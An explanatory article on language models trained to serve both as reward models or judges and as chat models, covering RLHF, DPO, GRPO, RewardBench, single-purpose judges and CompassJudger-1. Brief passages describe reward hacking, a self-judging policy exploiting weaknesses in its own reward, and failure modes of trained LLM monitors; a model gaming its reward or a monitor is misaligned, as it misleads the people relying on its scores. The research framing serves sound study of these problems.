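# Language models that serve both as reward models and as general chat models

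## Reward models, judges and chat models

A reward model scores answers, mainly to provide the training signal for a language model. A chat model is a language model trained to handle ordinary requests, such as explaining, translating, summarising and writing code. Developers long built the two as separate networks, even when both started as copies of the same model. Some newer systems use a single set of weights for both jobs, so the same network can answer a question and, given a different prompt, grade an answer to it. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam et al., 2024) introduced the name "all-in-one judge" for such a model. A model trained only to evaluate is a single-purpose judge.

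### Making a chat model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that tendency by training the model to imitate good answers to prompts. Good answers are expensive to write, and people can often tell which of two answers is better more easily than they can write the ideal one, so a further training stage uses comparisons or scores. The model being trained at this stage is called the policy.

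*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the version of this sequence that later work used as its reference point. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose written answers went into an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine sampled answers to each prompt in a second set of 33,000. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs. It then had the policy answer 31,000 prompts without human labels and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the policy towards answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model it started from.

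The penalty is used because a reward model only approximates human opinion. Training a policy to raise its score may produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a fixed rule that checks whether a final answer matches the known one, or whether a program passes its tests. The result of this check is called a verifiable reward. No such rule exists for advice, essays and most conversation.

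### Scalar reward models

Suppose a user asks why ice floats. One answer explains that water expands as it freezes, which leaves ice less dense than the liquid. Another claims that ice floats because it is cold. A scalar reward model takes in the prompt and one of the answers and outputs a single number. To train it, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers and $r$ for the score,

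$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Recent work still starts from this formula, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) does.

If the density answer scores 2.0 and the coldness answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that the first is better is about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human label. This loss is about 0.20 if the contractor preferred the density answer. If the contractor preferred the coldness answer, it is about 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability because only the difference counts. A scalar reward therefore has no natural zero, and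 OpenAI had to shift its reward model's output so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average.

### Judges

A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the practice, using general chat models with nothing but a suitable prompt. A minimal prompt of this kind might run:

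> Compare the two answers to the question below. Give your reasons briefly, then end with the letter of the better answer. Question: Why does ice float on water? Answer A: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. Answer B: Ice floats because it is colder than water.

A good verdict would be: "A correctly attributes floating to ice's lower density. B attributes it to a temperature difference, which does not explain floating. A." The sentences before the final letter are the critique. Some judges skip the critique and output only the letter.

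A judge model can compare two answers (pairwise judging) or grade one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10 (pointwise judging). Ten answers need ten pointwise grades but 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. Judging both orders is useful because the order can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24%, though both models are long superseded. Pointwise grades avoid the ordering problem but can miss small differences between answers, and they change more when one judge model replaces another. Despite such faults, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

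When developers use a judge's verdicts to train a policy, the judge is a generative reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first prompted existing chat models to judge, then fine-tuned models on written judgements, and more recently trained them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This last method suits judging well because a simple rule can check whether a verdict matches the human label.

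### Why a judge can share its weights with a chat model

A chat model's many layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final output layer converts that list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A scalar reward model outputs a single number instead. OpenAI's team built one by removing the final layer of the SFT model and training the rest to output a score. The model cannot write without that layer. Other developers keep the body of the model and add a small linear layer on top. The original output layer may still be there, but training with the ranking loss changes the layers beneath it without rewarding coherent text.

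A judge can keep the language model's ordinary output layer. *GRAM* (2025) describes both designs. The scalar model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, while the generative one is an ordinary language model that learns to predict the token "A" or "B" after a prompt containing the question and both answers. Because this is ordinary next-token prediction, judging data and general instruction data (ordinary prompts with good answers and no judging in them) can go into the same training run and use the same output layer, and the prompt alone determines which task the model does. A judge can also give graded scores, since the probability it assigns to "A" can serve as one. GRAM uses the logarithm of such a probability as its reward.

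### From scores to a better policy

Two training methods recur in the systems that follow. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The best possible policy for that aim has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

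$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $h_w$ be the logarithm of the policy's probability for the preferred answer divided by the reference model's, and let $h_l$ be the same quantity for the rejected answer. Averaged over the preference pairs, the loss is

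$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big].$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that the preferred answer is better is 0.5. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −1.0. The difference is 1.5, which again gives a probability of about 0.82. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have the largest effect on the weight updates.

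The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". In a narrow sense, every chat model trained with DPO does have a score for any answer, which is the log-ratio between the probability it assigns to the answer and the probability the reference model assigns. This score is a by-product of training. It differs from a written verdict because the model reads no instructions about how to judge and produces no critique.

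The other method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), and a reward model or a rule scores each of them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two have an advantage of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, stresses that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. A judge can therefore add two points to every answer in a group without affecting training, but if it gives them all the same score, the policy learns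 nothing from the comparison.

Both pairwise and pointwise reward models can be used with either DPO or GRPO. DPO trains on preference pairs, which can come from pairwise verdicts or from pairing the answers with the highest and lowest pointwise scores. GRPO needs a score for each answer in the group.

### RewardBench

Most comparisons of judges quote their accuracy on RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of trios that each contain a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A person verified each choice, and many of the choices have a definite reason, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. A reward model is correct on a trio if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random scoring is correct 50% of the time.

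| Section | Trios | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct reply against a plainly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Subtle differences, including answers built to fool judges |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing what is dangerous, answering what only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics and code against faulty versions |

A fifth section, Prior Sets, collects test data from older preference datasets and has half the weight of each other section, partly because its labels are noisy. The sections differ considerably in difficulty. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model trained with DPO and scored by its log-ratio, reached 97.5% on Chat, 60.5% on Chat Hard and only 52.8%, barely above chance, on Prior Sets. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generally do poorly on older preference data.

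By a rough calculation from the section sizes, chance in the selection of prompts moves the average of the four main sections by about three-quarters of a point, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one judge is better than another. The test also doesn't involve training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, and found that training a judge too far on static accuracy can make it less useful as a reward.

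### The case for one model and the worries about it

The most basic argument is that judging draws on the same abilities as answering. A judge has to know some physics to see that an explanation of ice is wrong, and has to follow instructions to apply a grading scheme. Zheng and colleagues found a small piece of evidence for this when they had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. The same experiments show that a model that can solve a problem can still misjudge answers to it. GPT-4 correctly calculated the total price of some books as $280, but when it had to judge between answers of $115 and $295, it listed the right subtotals, added them up to $295 and declared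 that answer correct.

Using one model as both policy and judge also reduces the number of networks needed for training. PPO usually uses four: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the value model, and if the policy also does the judging, no separate reward model is needed. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also criticize separate training for keeping preference data from the policy and instruction data from the reward model, though each might benefit from both. The saving is limited because a judge that writes out its reasons uses computing time for every grade. Sharing weights also fixes the judge at the size of the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, larger judges that answered without a critique kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy even after they exceeded its size.

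Lu and colleagues put most weight on a third argument, "competence mismatch". A frozen reward model learned from the answers of an earlier, weaker policy, and as the policy improves, the differences between its answers become too fine for the reward model to detect. In self-rewarding, the policy grades its own answers, so it might get better at answering and grading together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large system that works this way. For tasks without a checkable answer, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself as the judge, and it claims that few human annotations suffice. To address the same problem, DeepSeekMath instead kept a separate reward model and retrained it on the policy's newer answers, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

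One concern is that training a model to judge may weaken its ordinary abilities. Neural networks tend to lose skills that training stops exercising. DeepSeekMath reports an example involving code and mathematics. A small model trained on code solved 25.0% of the problems in a programming test, but only 12.2% after a further stage of training purely on mathematics. Training on judging data, which has a uniform format and short verdicts, could plausibly weaken conversational ability in the same way.

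The usual remedy is to mix the two kinds of data, but the ordinary training may weaken the model's judging. When DeepSeek's researchers trained the small model on code and mathematics together, its programming score held up at 29.3%, but it solved only 17.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 20.5% after training on mathematics alone. They suspected that a model of 1.3 billion parameters was too small to absorb both. Experiments would be needed to show whether larger models avoid this trade-off, and whether judging and answering compete as code and mathematics did here.

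The remaining concern is that a model may not judge its own answers independently. A model that has wrongly learned that ice floats because it is cold may give that answer and then, as judge, approve it. Training would reinforce the mistake, and the rising score would look like progress. A judge may also rate its own answers above equally good answers by other models, a tendency called self-preference. Zheng and colleagues looked for this tendency but could not confirm it with the data they had. Lu and colleagues favour a single model but acknowledge that, without outside preference labels, it may exploit weaknesses in its own reward instead of improving.

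## Judges trained only to judge and what they lost

Many early trained judges were single-purpose. Developers fine-tuned an open model of 7 or 13 billion parameters on judgements alone and offered it as a cheaper and more private replacement for GPT-4. Each judge came close to GPT-4 on a test set that its own developers had built in much the same way as the training data, but these results did not show how well it would do on anything else.

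Training a model only to judge could weaken three of its abilities. A judge that learned to compare two answers may be unable to follow a new format, such as grading one answer alone. Even in its usual format, it may misjudge new content, such as answers from a more recent model. It may also get worse at ordinary tasks, like explaining why ice floats. Only this last loss would directly prevent a judge from also serving as a chat model, and the first systematic study of these judges didn't measure it.

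### Four judges on each other's tests

That study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues), first appeared in March 2024. It ran four published judges on one another's test sets, changing each judge's usual prompt as little as possible. JudgeLM scores both answers in a pair, PandaLM picks the better of two, Prometheus grades a single answer against a written criterion, and Auto-J can either pick or grade. In the table, the first three columns of results show the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. The Prometheus column shows the correlation between the judge's grades and the reference grades, where 1 is perfect.

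| Judge | Format in training | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Two scores for a pair | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Choice from a pair | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Choice or single grade | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | Single grade | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | General chat model | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
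| GPT-4 | General chat model | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

The judges' performance dropped most when the format changed. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairs of answers, and both did much worse than GPT-3.5 at grading single answers. Prometheus graded single answers better than GPT-4 but matched fewer than 30% of the labels on every pairwise test. Much of that failure came from the pairwise format. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus grade the two answers separately and then compared the grades, its agreement on the Auto-J test rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, which is above GPT-3.5. Prometheus could still tell better answers from worse ones fairly well, but only in the format it was trained on. Unfamiliar material in that format did not hurt its grading, since its correlation stayed at 0.87 on an out-of-domain version of its own test.

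Moving between two pairwise formats was easier, though not always. JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's test, but PandaLM scored 16 points below JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test. Auto-J was trained on two formats and did better than the other trained judges on unfamiliar tests. It was also larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM, so its broader training may not be the only reason. GPT-4 supplied the labels for both the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so a judge that beats GPT-4 on either one may only have learned how GPT-4 graded under one particular prompt.

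Huang and colleagues also tested the four judges on harder material. On conversations of several turns, the judges were right 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4. They did worse still on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In its four adversarial parts, the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The trained judges chose correctly in 17% to 47% of these cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

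These results do not show that judge training caused the weakness, because they mainly compare the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, general models from OpenAI, rather than with the open models the judges were trained from. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may well have preferred fluent answers before it was trained to judge. Huang and colleagues suspected that the bias came from learning to write fluent text, since a small classifier that could not write text beat the best of the judges on each of the four adversarial parts, by 2 to 16 points.

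The judges' responses to new instructions are more direct evidence of a loss. When prompted to give reasons before a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept producing their original output without reasons. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 64.4% to 70.0%. Prompts that named a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, mostly made no difference either. On a set of question-answering cases, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with a prompt about invented facts and 59.6% of the time with its usual prompt.

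Huang and colleagues concluded that the judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions, but one of their own results suggests that this is too strong. On pairs that differed in safety, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J still responded to the prompt's instructions to some extent.

### A text generator that behaves like a classifier

A judge that keeps its ordinary output layer can in principle still write any text. Huang and colleagues tested whether this ability affected its verdicts. For each of the four published judges, they trained three new ones on the same data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was also Vicuna, but with a new linear layer that output a class or a score directly. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that reads text but does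 not generate it.

The three models did about equally well. On the JudgeLM test, the writing Vicuna scored 82.4%, the classifying Vicuna 82.2% and DeBERTa 81.3%. Their correlations on the Prometheus test were 0.83, 0.85 and 0.84. DeBERTa fell behind only on the Auto-J test, probably because many of the examples there are longer than the 512 tokens it can read.

The three judges also gave similar verdicts on individual cases. Huang and colleagues measured this with F1, which reaches 100 when two sets of verdicts are identical. On the JudgeLM test, the trained judges scored 83 to 85 against each other but only about 65 against GPT-4. The writing Vicuna scored 72 against the correct labels, so its verdicts were closer to those of the other trained judges than to the labels. This suggests that the three made some of the same mistakes and had learned the same regularities from the same data.

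From this, Huang and colleagues argued that a judge fine-tuned on one task with one prompt template becomes a "task-specific classifier", overfitted to its training data. The experiment supports this claim for verdicts, since Vicuna's ability to write added almost nothing to them and a far smaller network could learn to give nearly the same ones. It doesn't show that the Vicuna judge that wrote out its verdicts had lost all its other abilities. Two models can agree on which answer is better even if only one of them can also translate a letter, and the study didn't test the judges on tasks like that.

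Huang and colleagues still found such judges useful when paired with GPT-4. They measured how strongly a judge concentrated its probability on a few tokens, relative to the model it started from, and sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. Average accuracy across four test sets rose from 69.7% for JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. The judge was reliable on cases like those in its training data, and its confidence helped to identify them.

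The four judges are now of historical interest, but later work has found similar failures. Cao and colleagues found that single-purpose judges failed on the unfamiliar formats in JudgerBench, the test they built for CompassJudger-1. *RubriX* (2026) describes a judge that matches an answer to one of several written quality levels. On new rubrics from the sources used in its training, it beat Jev, a general-purpose judge, by 18.3 percentage points, but Jev did better on unfamiliar styles of rubric. Narrow training data may not fully explain that weakness, because RubriX encodes the answer and the level descriptions separately and never processes them together.

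### Answering the old question

Huang and colleagues inferred from their results what had happened during training. Martin and Roger ran a more controlled experiment in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (May 2026), training Qwen3 chat models as classifiers. Each model read a conversation and a written criterion, then answered yes or no in a single token. The criteria concerned harm rather than answer quality, but the set-up resembles a judge that gives a verdict without writing a critique.

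Martin and Roger found two ways in which the trained model failed to follow its prompt, one of which they call overflowing. A model trained to say whether a conversation involved a cyberattack learned a broader rule and began to flag conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation too, although the prompt still asked only about cyberattacks.

The other failure is that the model keeps answering the question it was trained on when asked a different one. Martin and Roger gave a model the same sort of training, then showed it similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. It kept saying yes to the harmful ones, even though it had answered this question correctly before training.

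Both failures happened because every training example of a given kind came with the same question, so the model could learn the rule without using the question. A judge trained only to compare answers for accuracy could fail in the same way, choosing the more accurate answer even when a user asked which was shorter.

Rewording the criterion, or asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0", did not change the trained model's performance. Sticking appeared when a new question came with conversations very like those in training, but not in the experiments on transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks, which looked quite different. This problem is milder than the rigid output of JudgeLM and PandaLM, although switching from "1" to "yes" is also a much smaller change than switching from comparing pairs of responses to grading single ones.

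Further training on general instruction data largely repaired both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original classification task. When Martin and Roger shuffled classification examples together with ordinary answers, the classification examples had little effect, because each contributes one token to the loss while an ordinary answer contributes thousands. But when they did the classification training first, its benefit survived a second stage of about 800 million tokens of ordinary answers. The same Qwen3 model had written those answers before training, so the second stage didn't also have to teach it a new style.

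### Newer answers and new questions

A judge used in training has to assess a policy that keeps changing, so its performance on new content matters even if the format stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025). They collected answers to difficult mathematics problems from a group of older, weaker models and a group of newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. They trained three chat models as judges on one group's answers and tested them on both.

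The results below are for the largest judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Older models' answers, new questions | Newer models' answers, new questions | Newer models' answers, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% | 37.7% |
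| Trained on older models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% | 72.2% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% | 79.1% |

The judge trained on older answers lost 3.2 points when judging newer ones, and the untrained model lost 2.7. Across all the judges in the mathematics experiment, the loss was between 0.9 and 6.2 points after training and between 2.7 and 4.7 points before it. Singh and colleagues found a drop for every model and training method they tried, and concluded that such judges are not future-proof. However, much of the drop is probably due to newer models' mistakes, which seem to be harder for any judge to detect.

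Retraining judges on newer answers improved them by 0.3 to 7.6 points on new mathematics questions. This gives some support to Lu and colleagues' concern about competence mismatch, in which a frozen reward model falls behind an improving policy. But the effect was modest, and it was even smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields. Judges trained only on older answers were still far better than untrained ones.

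The limits of the training were clearer on new questions. The judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on fresh answers to its training questions but only 69.7% on new questions from the same collection. The untrained model did equally well on both, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. The judge had probably learned something about the training problems, perhaps even their solutions, that didn't help it with new ones. It still judged new problems at least as well as it had before training. Singh and colleagues used one pairwise format throughout and did not test the judges on ordinary tasks.

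### When the cue moves

Training can also teach a judge a shortcut that an ordinary test set doesn't reveal. In October 2026, Xu and Gao reported an extreme case in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Their judges read a log of an AI agent playing a text game and had to name the step at which it went wrong. The benchmark's creators had inserted one error into each 30-step log. Because of how they did this, the agent's written reasoning ran up to the error and then stopped in 310 of the 311 logs. Anyone who noticed this could find the error without reading the reasoning.

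Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on these logs, with two training runs for each size. On logs from tasks not used in training, all four judges scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1 with only a prompt scored 58.8%. The researchers then filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, but left the error itself in place.

| Judge | Original logs | Logs with added reasoning |
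|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 0.6–2.3% |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 64.0–68.8% |
| 8B model, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 58.8% | 54.7% |

The added text lowered the scores of judges without fine-tuning by at most 9 points and those of fine-tuned judges by 31 to 99, so general confusion probably doesn't explain the larger drops. Whenever an answer became wrong, the judge had picked a step after the error, usually near the end of the log. The fine-tuned judges had therefore come to depend on where the reasoning stopped, although few of them simply picked the new last step that contained reasoning.

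On the altered logs, the smaller model scored below the 5.5% it had scored on the original logs before fine-tuning. The larger model lost about a third of its accuracy but still did much better than the same model without fine-tuning. It may have learned something real about errors, or it may have used a second cue. Xu and Gao showed that the wording of a single step also gave the error away, since a simple word-based classifier still found it in 91% of the altered logs. The experiment covers one set of logs with an unusually strong flaw, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about judges in general. It does show that a judge can score almost perfectly on held-out examples with almost no ability to do the task, if those examples share the flaw.

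### Ordinary ability

These failures don't show whether a trained judge can still work as a chat model. Huang and colleagues found judges that could not change their output format, so it is plausible that these judges also lost ordinary ability, but the study did not measure this.

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 42,000 examples of cyber-harm classification, then tested it on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on MMLU-Pro. Its scores barely changed, going from 0.854 to 0.856 on IFEval and from 0.595 to 0.596 on MMLU-Pro. The same kind of training had produced overflowing and sticking. A model can therefore ignore a new question about familiar material and still follow instructions normally elsewhere, so a failure to follow new judging prompts is weak evidence that it has lost its ordinary skills.

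The training in that experiment was light. Martin and Roger froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, and each example taught the model only one token. Teaching a judge to write whole critiques changes far more of what it writes and might do more damage. However, *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that a judge that explains its verdicts step by step scored comparably to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ordinary tasks.

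## CompassJudger-1 and the mixing of judge data with ordinary data

The single-purpose judges of 2023 each handled one or two evaluation formats. GPT-4 could follow almost any judging prompt, but it was closed and users paid for every use. In October 2024, Cao and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory released CompassJudger-1, an open model in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tried to get the same flexibility as GPT-4 by training it on many judging formats together with ordinary chat data. Their team runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing language models, where different tests need different judging prompts and outputs.

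The CompassJudger-1 paper claims that the model can act as a reward model, either by grading one answer or by choosing between two. It also claims that the model can follow whatever evaluation format a prompt prescribes, write critiques, and do ordinary tasks like any chat model.

The model card that Cao and colleagues published has examples of judging and of ordinary ability. In one, a user wants a five-letter word that starts with A and contains D, R and O, with D not in second place. One assistant answers "aardvark" and the other "ardor". The model is told to reply with only a letter, and it outputs "B". In another example, which involves two folk tunes, the model is told to compose its own tune first, then compare the two answers, then pick one of five labels from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". It does all of this and rates A slightly better. Given a poem about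 autumn that was supposed to avoid the words "fallen leaves", the model identifies the phrase in the last line and rewrites it. In the much thinner example of ordinary ability, a user asks for help with judging something and the model politely agrees.

### Building the training set

Cao and colleagues started with about two million candidate examples. The totals in the table are sums of the rounded sizes they list for each dataset.

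| Source | Candidates | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public judge data | 826,000 | Grades, choices and some critiques, including the data behind JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J |
| Public reward data | 1,067,000 | Preference pairs with a verdict but no reasons |
| The laboratory's own judge data | 60,000 | Grades, choices and critiques in Chinese and English |
| The laboratory's own reward data | 88,000 | Preference pairs, mostly on Chinese mathematics |

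General instruction data came on top of this, from the laboratory's internal collection for fine-tuning chat models.

Much of the public judge data contained verdicts from ChatGPT and other already outdated models, so Cao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, a large open chat model from Alibaba, judge the same answers again. CompassJudger-1 therefore learned partly by imitating Qwen's verdicts, and Cao and colleagues describe no check of those verdicts against human labels. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which presents the successor model, added that check and kept only the new verdicts that agreed with the labels.

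To balance the topics, the team next used a language model to sort each question into one of 33 categories, including legal advice, pet care and programming. They then sampled less from large categories and more from small ones, because balanced data had worked better when they trained general models. The laboratory's own judge data came from tests it had run while developing its chat model InternLM2.5. Strong models had already judged the answers in those tests, so the team included about 20,000 of the examples without re-labelling them.

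The reward data was plentiful but lacked written reasons. In early experiments, using too much of it caused what Cao and colleagues call "model collapse". They limited how much of it they used and generated reasons for some of it, especially for reasoning and mathematics problems. This gave them about 500,000 entries.

The final set has about 900,000 examples in a 1:3:1 ratio, with roughly 180,000 of critique data, 540,000 of reward data and 180,000 of general instruction data. The critique share is too small to hold the 500,000 entries with generated reasons, so either a large part of the reward data also included reasons or most of those entries were left out of the final set. Cao and colleagues don't say which.

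The CompassJudger-1 models are Qwen2.5 models trained by supervised fine-tuning, with two passes through the data and no reinforcement learning. The model card for the largest judge lists the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B as its starting point, not Alibaba's chat version. If the smaller judges also started from pretrained models, the general instruction data had to help turn text predictors into chat models, rather than preserve the skills of existing chat models.

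### JudgerBench

RewardBench only tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. Cao and colleagues built JudgerBench to also test whether a judge follows other formats.

Part A consists of about 1,500 pairs of answers with human votes, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge can give its verdict on each pair as a single letter. The English votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and the Chinese votes come from OpenCompass's equivalent. About a third of the pairs come from multi-turn conversations. The team included pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, because judges tend to favour longer ones.

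Part B imitates a judge's work on a testing platform. It takes 100 questions from each of four existing tests (AlignBench, ArenaHard, FoFo and WildBench) and answers from ten models of similar strength. The judge has to use each test's format, such as a grade for one answer in FoFo or one of five labels in WildBench. This part has no human labels, so GPT-4o's verdicts on all the answers are the reference.

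Part B measures accuracy, the share of individual verdicts that match GPT-4o's, and correlation, which compares the ten models' average scores under the judge with their average scores under GPT-4o. Correlation is the more lenient measure because errors on single answers can cancel out in an average. Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, for example, reached a correlation of 0.874 with an accuracy of only 0.590. The overall JudgerBench score is the mean of the English and Chinese accuracies from part A and the accuracy and correlation from part B.

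GPT-4o gets a perfect 1 on half of these by construction, so its overall score of 0.818 is not a fair measure of its lead. On the human votes it was right 66.4% of the time in English and 60.8% in Chinese. A judge can also lose points in part B for being right where GPT-4o was wrong, as could happen with an example that Cao and colleagues print. The user asked for a chord progression in C Lydian, a musical scale. GPT-4o preferred answer B and criticised answer A for explaining F Lydian, which A never mentions. It also attributed to B a chord that occurs only in A. Part B measures agreement with a strong judge, which is useful to a laboratory that wants a cheaper replacement for GPT-4o but is not a direct measure of how well a model judges.

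### Too many verdicts without reasons

To find the right amount of reward data, Cao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions with six different shares of it.

| Share of reward data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.810 | 0.633 |
| 33% | 0.812 | 0.646 |
| 50% | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| 66% | 0.831 | 0.697 |
| 75% | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| 83% | 0.834 | 0.438 |

Increasing the share of reward data up to 66% improved scores on both tests. Beyond that, RewardBench scores hardly changed, while JudgerBench scores fell sharply. The model with the highest RewardBench score had the lowest JudgerBench score of the six.

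Cao and colleagues explain that the model overfitted and began to give simple outputs like those of a reward model. In a training example with only a verdict, the prompt contains two answers and the correct output is a letter. If most of the training set looks like this, the safest prediction after any judging prompt is a letter followed by the end of the text. Instructions to write reasons or use five labels appear in only a small part of the data, so the model gets little training in following them. RewardBench doesn't reveal the problem because it only requires a letter. For a similar reason, Martin and Roger's classifiers kept answering their old question.

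The overall scores fit this explanation. A score of 0.438 means that the four components add up to 1.75. Even if the model had only guessed on part A, scoring 0.5 in each language, its two part B scores would add up to only 0.75, compared with 1.64 for the released 7B model. Most of the loss must therefore have occurred in part B, which has prescribed formats, although Cao and colleagues published only the overall scores.

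The damage may come from the surplus of bare verdicts or from the shortage of critiques and ordinary answers. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, because raising the share of reward data, here to 83%, leaves less room for the rest. The damage also depends on how the training software weights short outputs. Short verdicts had little influence in Martin and Roger's mixed training but evidently had more in CompassJudger-1. That model's paper doesn't describe the weighting.

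Based on these results, Cao and colleagues recommend 50% to 70% reward data. The published ratio of 1:3:1 fits that range if the percentage refers to the whole training set, of which reward data makes up 60%. Reward data would be 75% of the judging data alone, a share that did badly in the experiment. The released 7B model has exactly the same scores as the 66% version, so the published ratio may be approximate.

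### What the ordinary data added

The general instruction data in CompassJudger-1's training mix should make it a chat model as well as a judge. Cao and colleagues trained the 7B model with and without this data and concluded that the right amount preserves general ability and improves judging.

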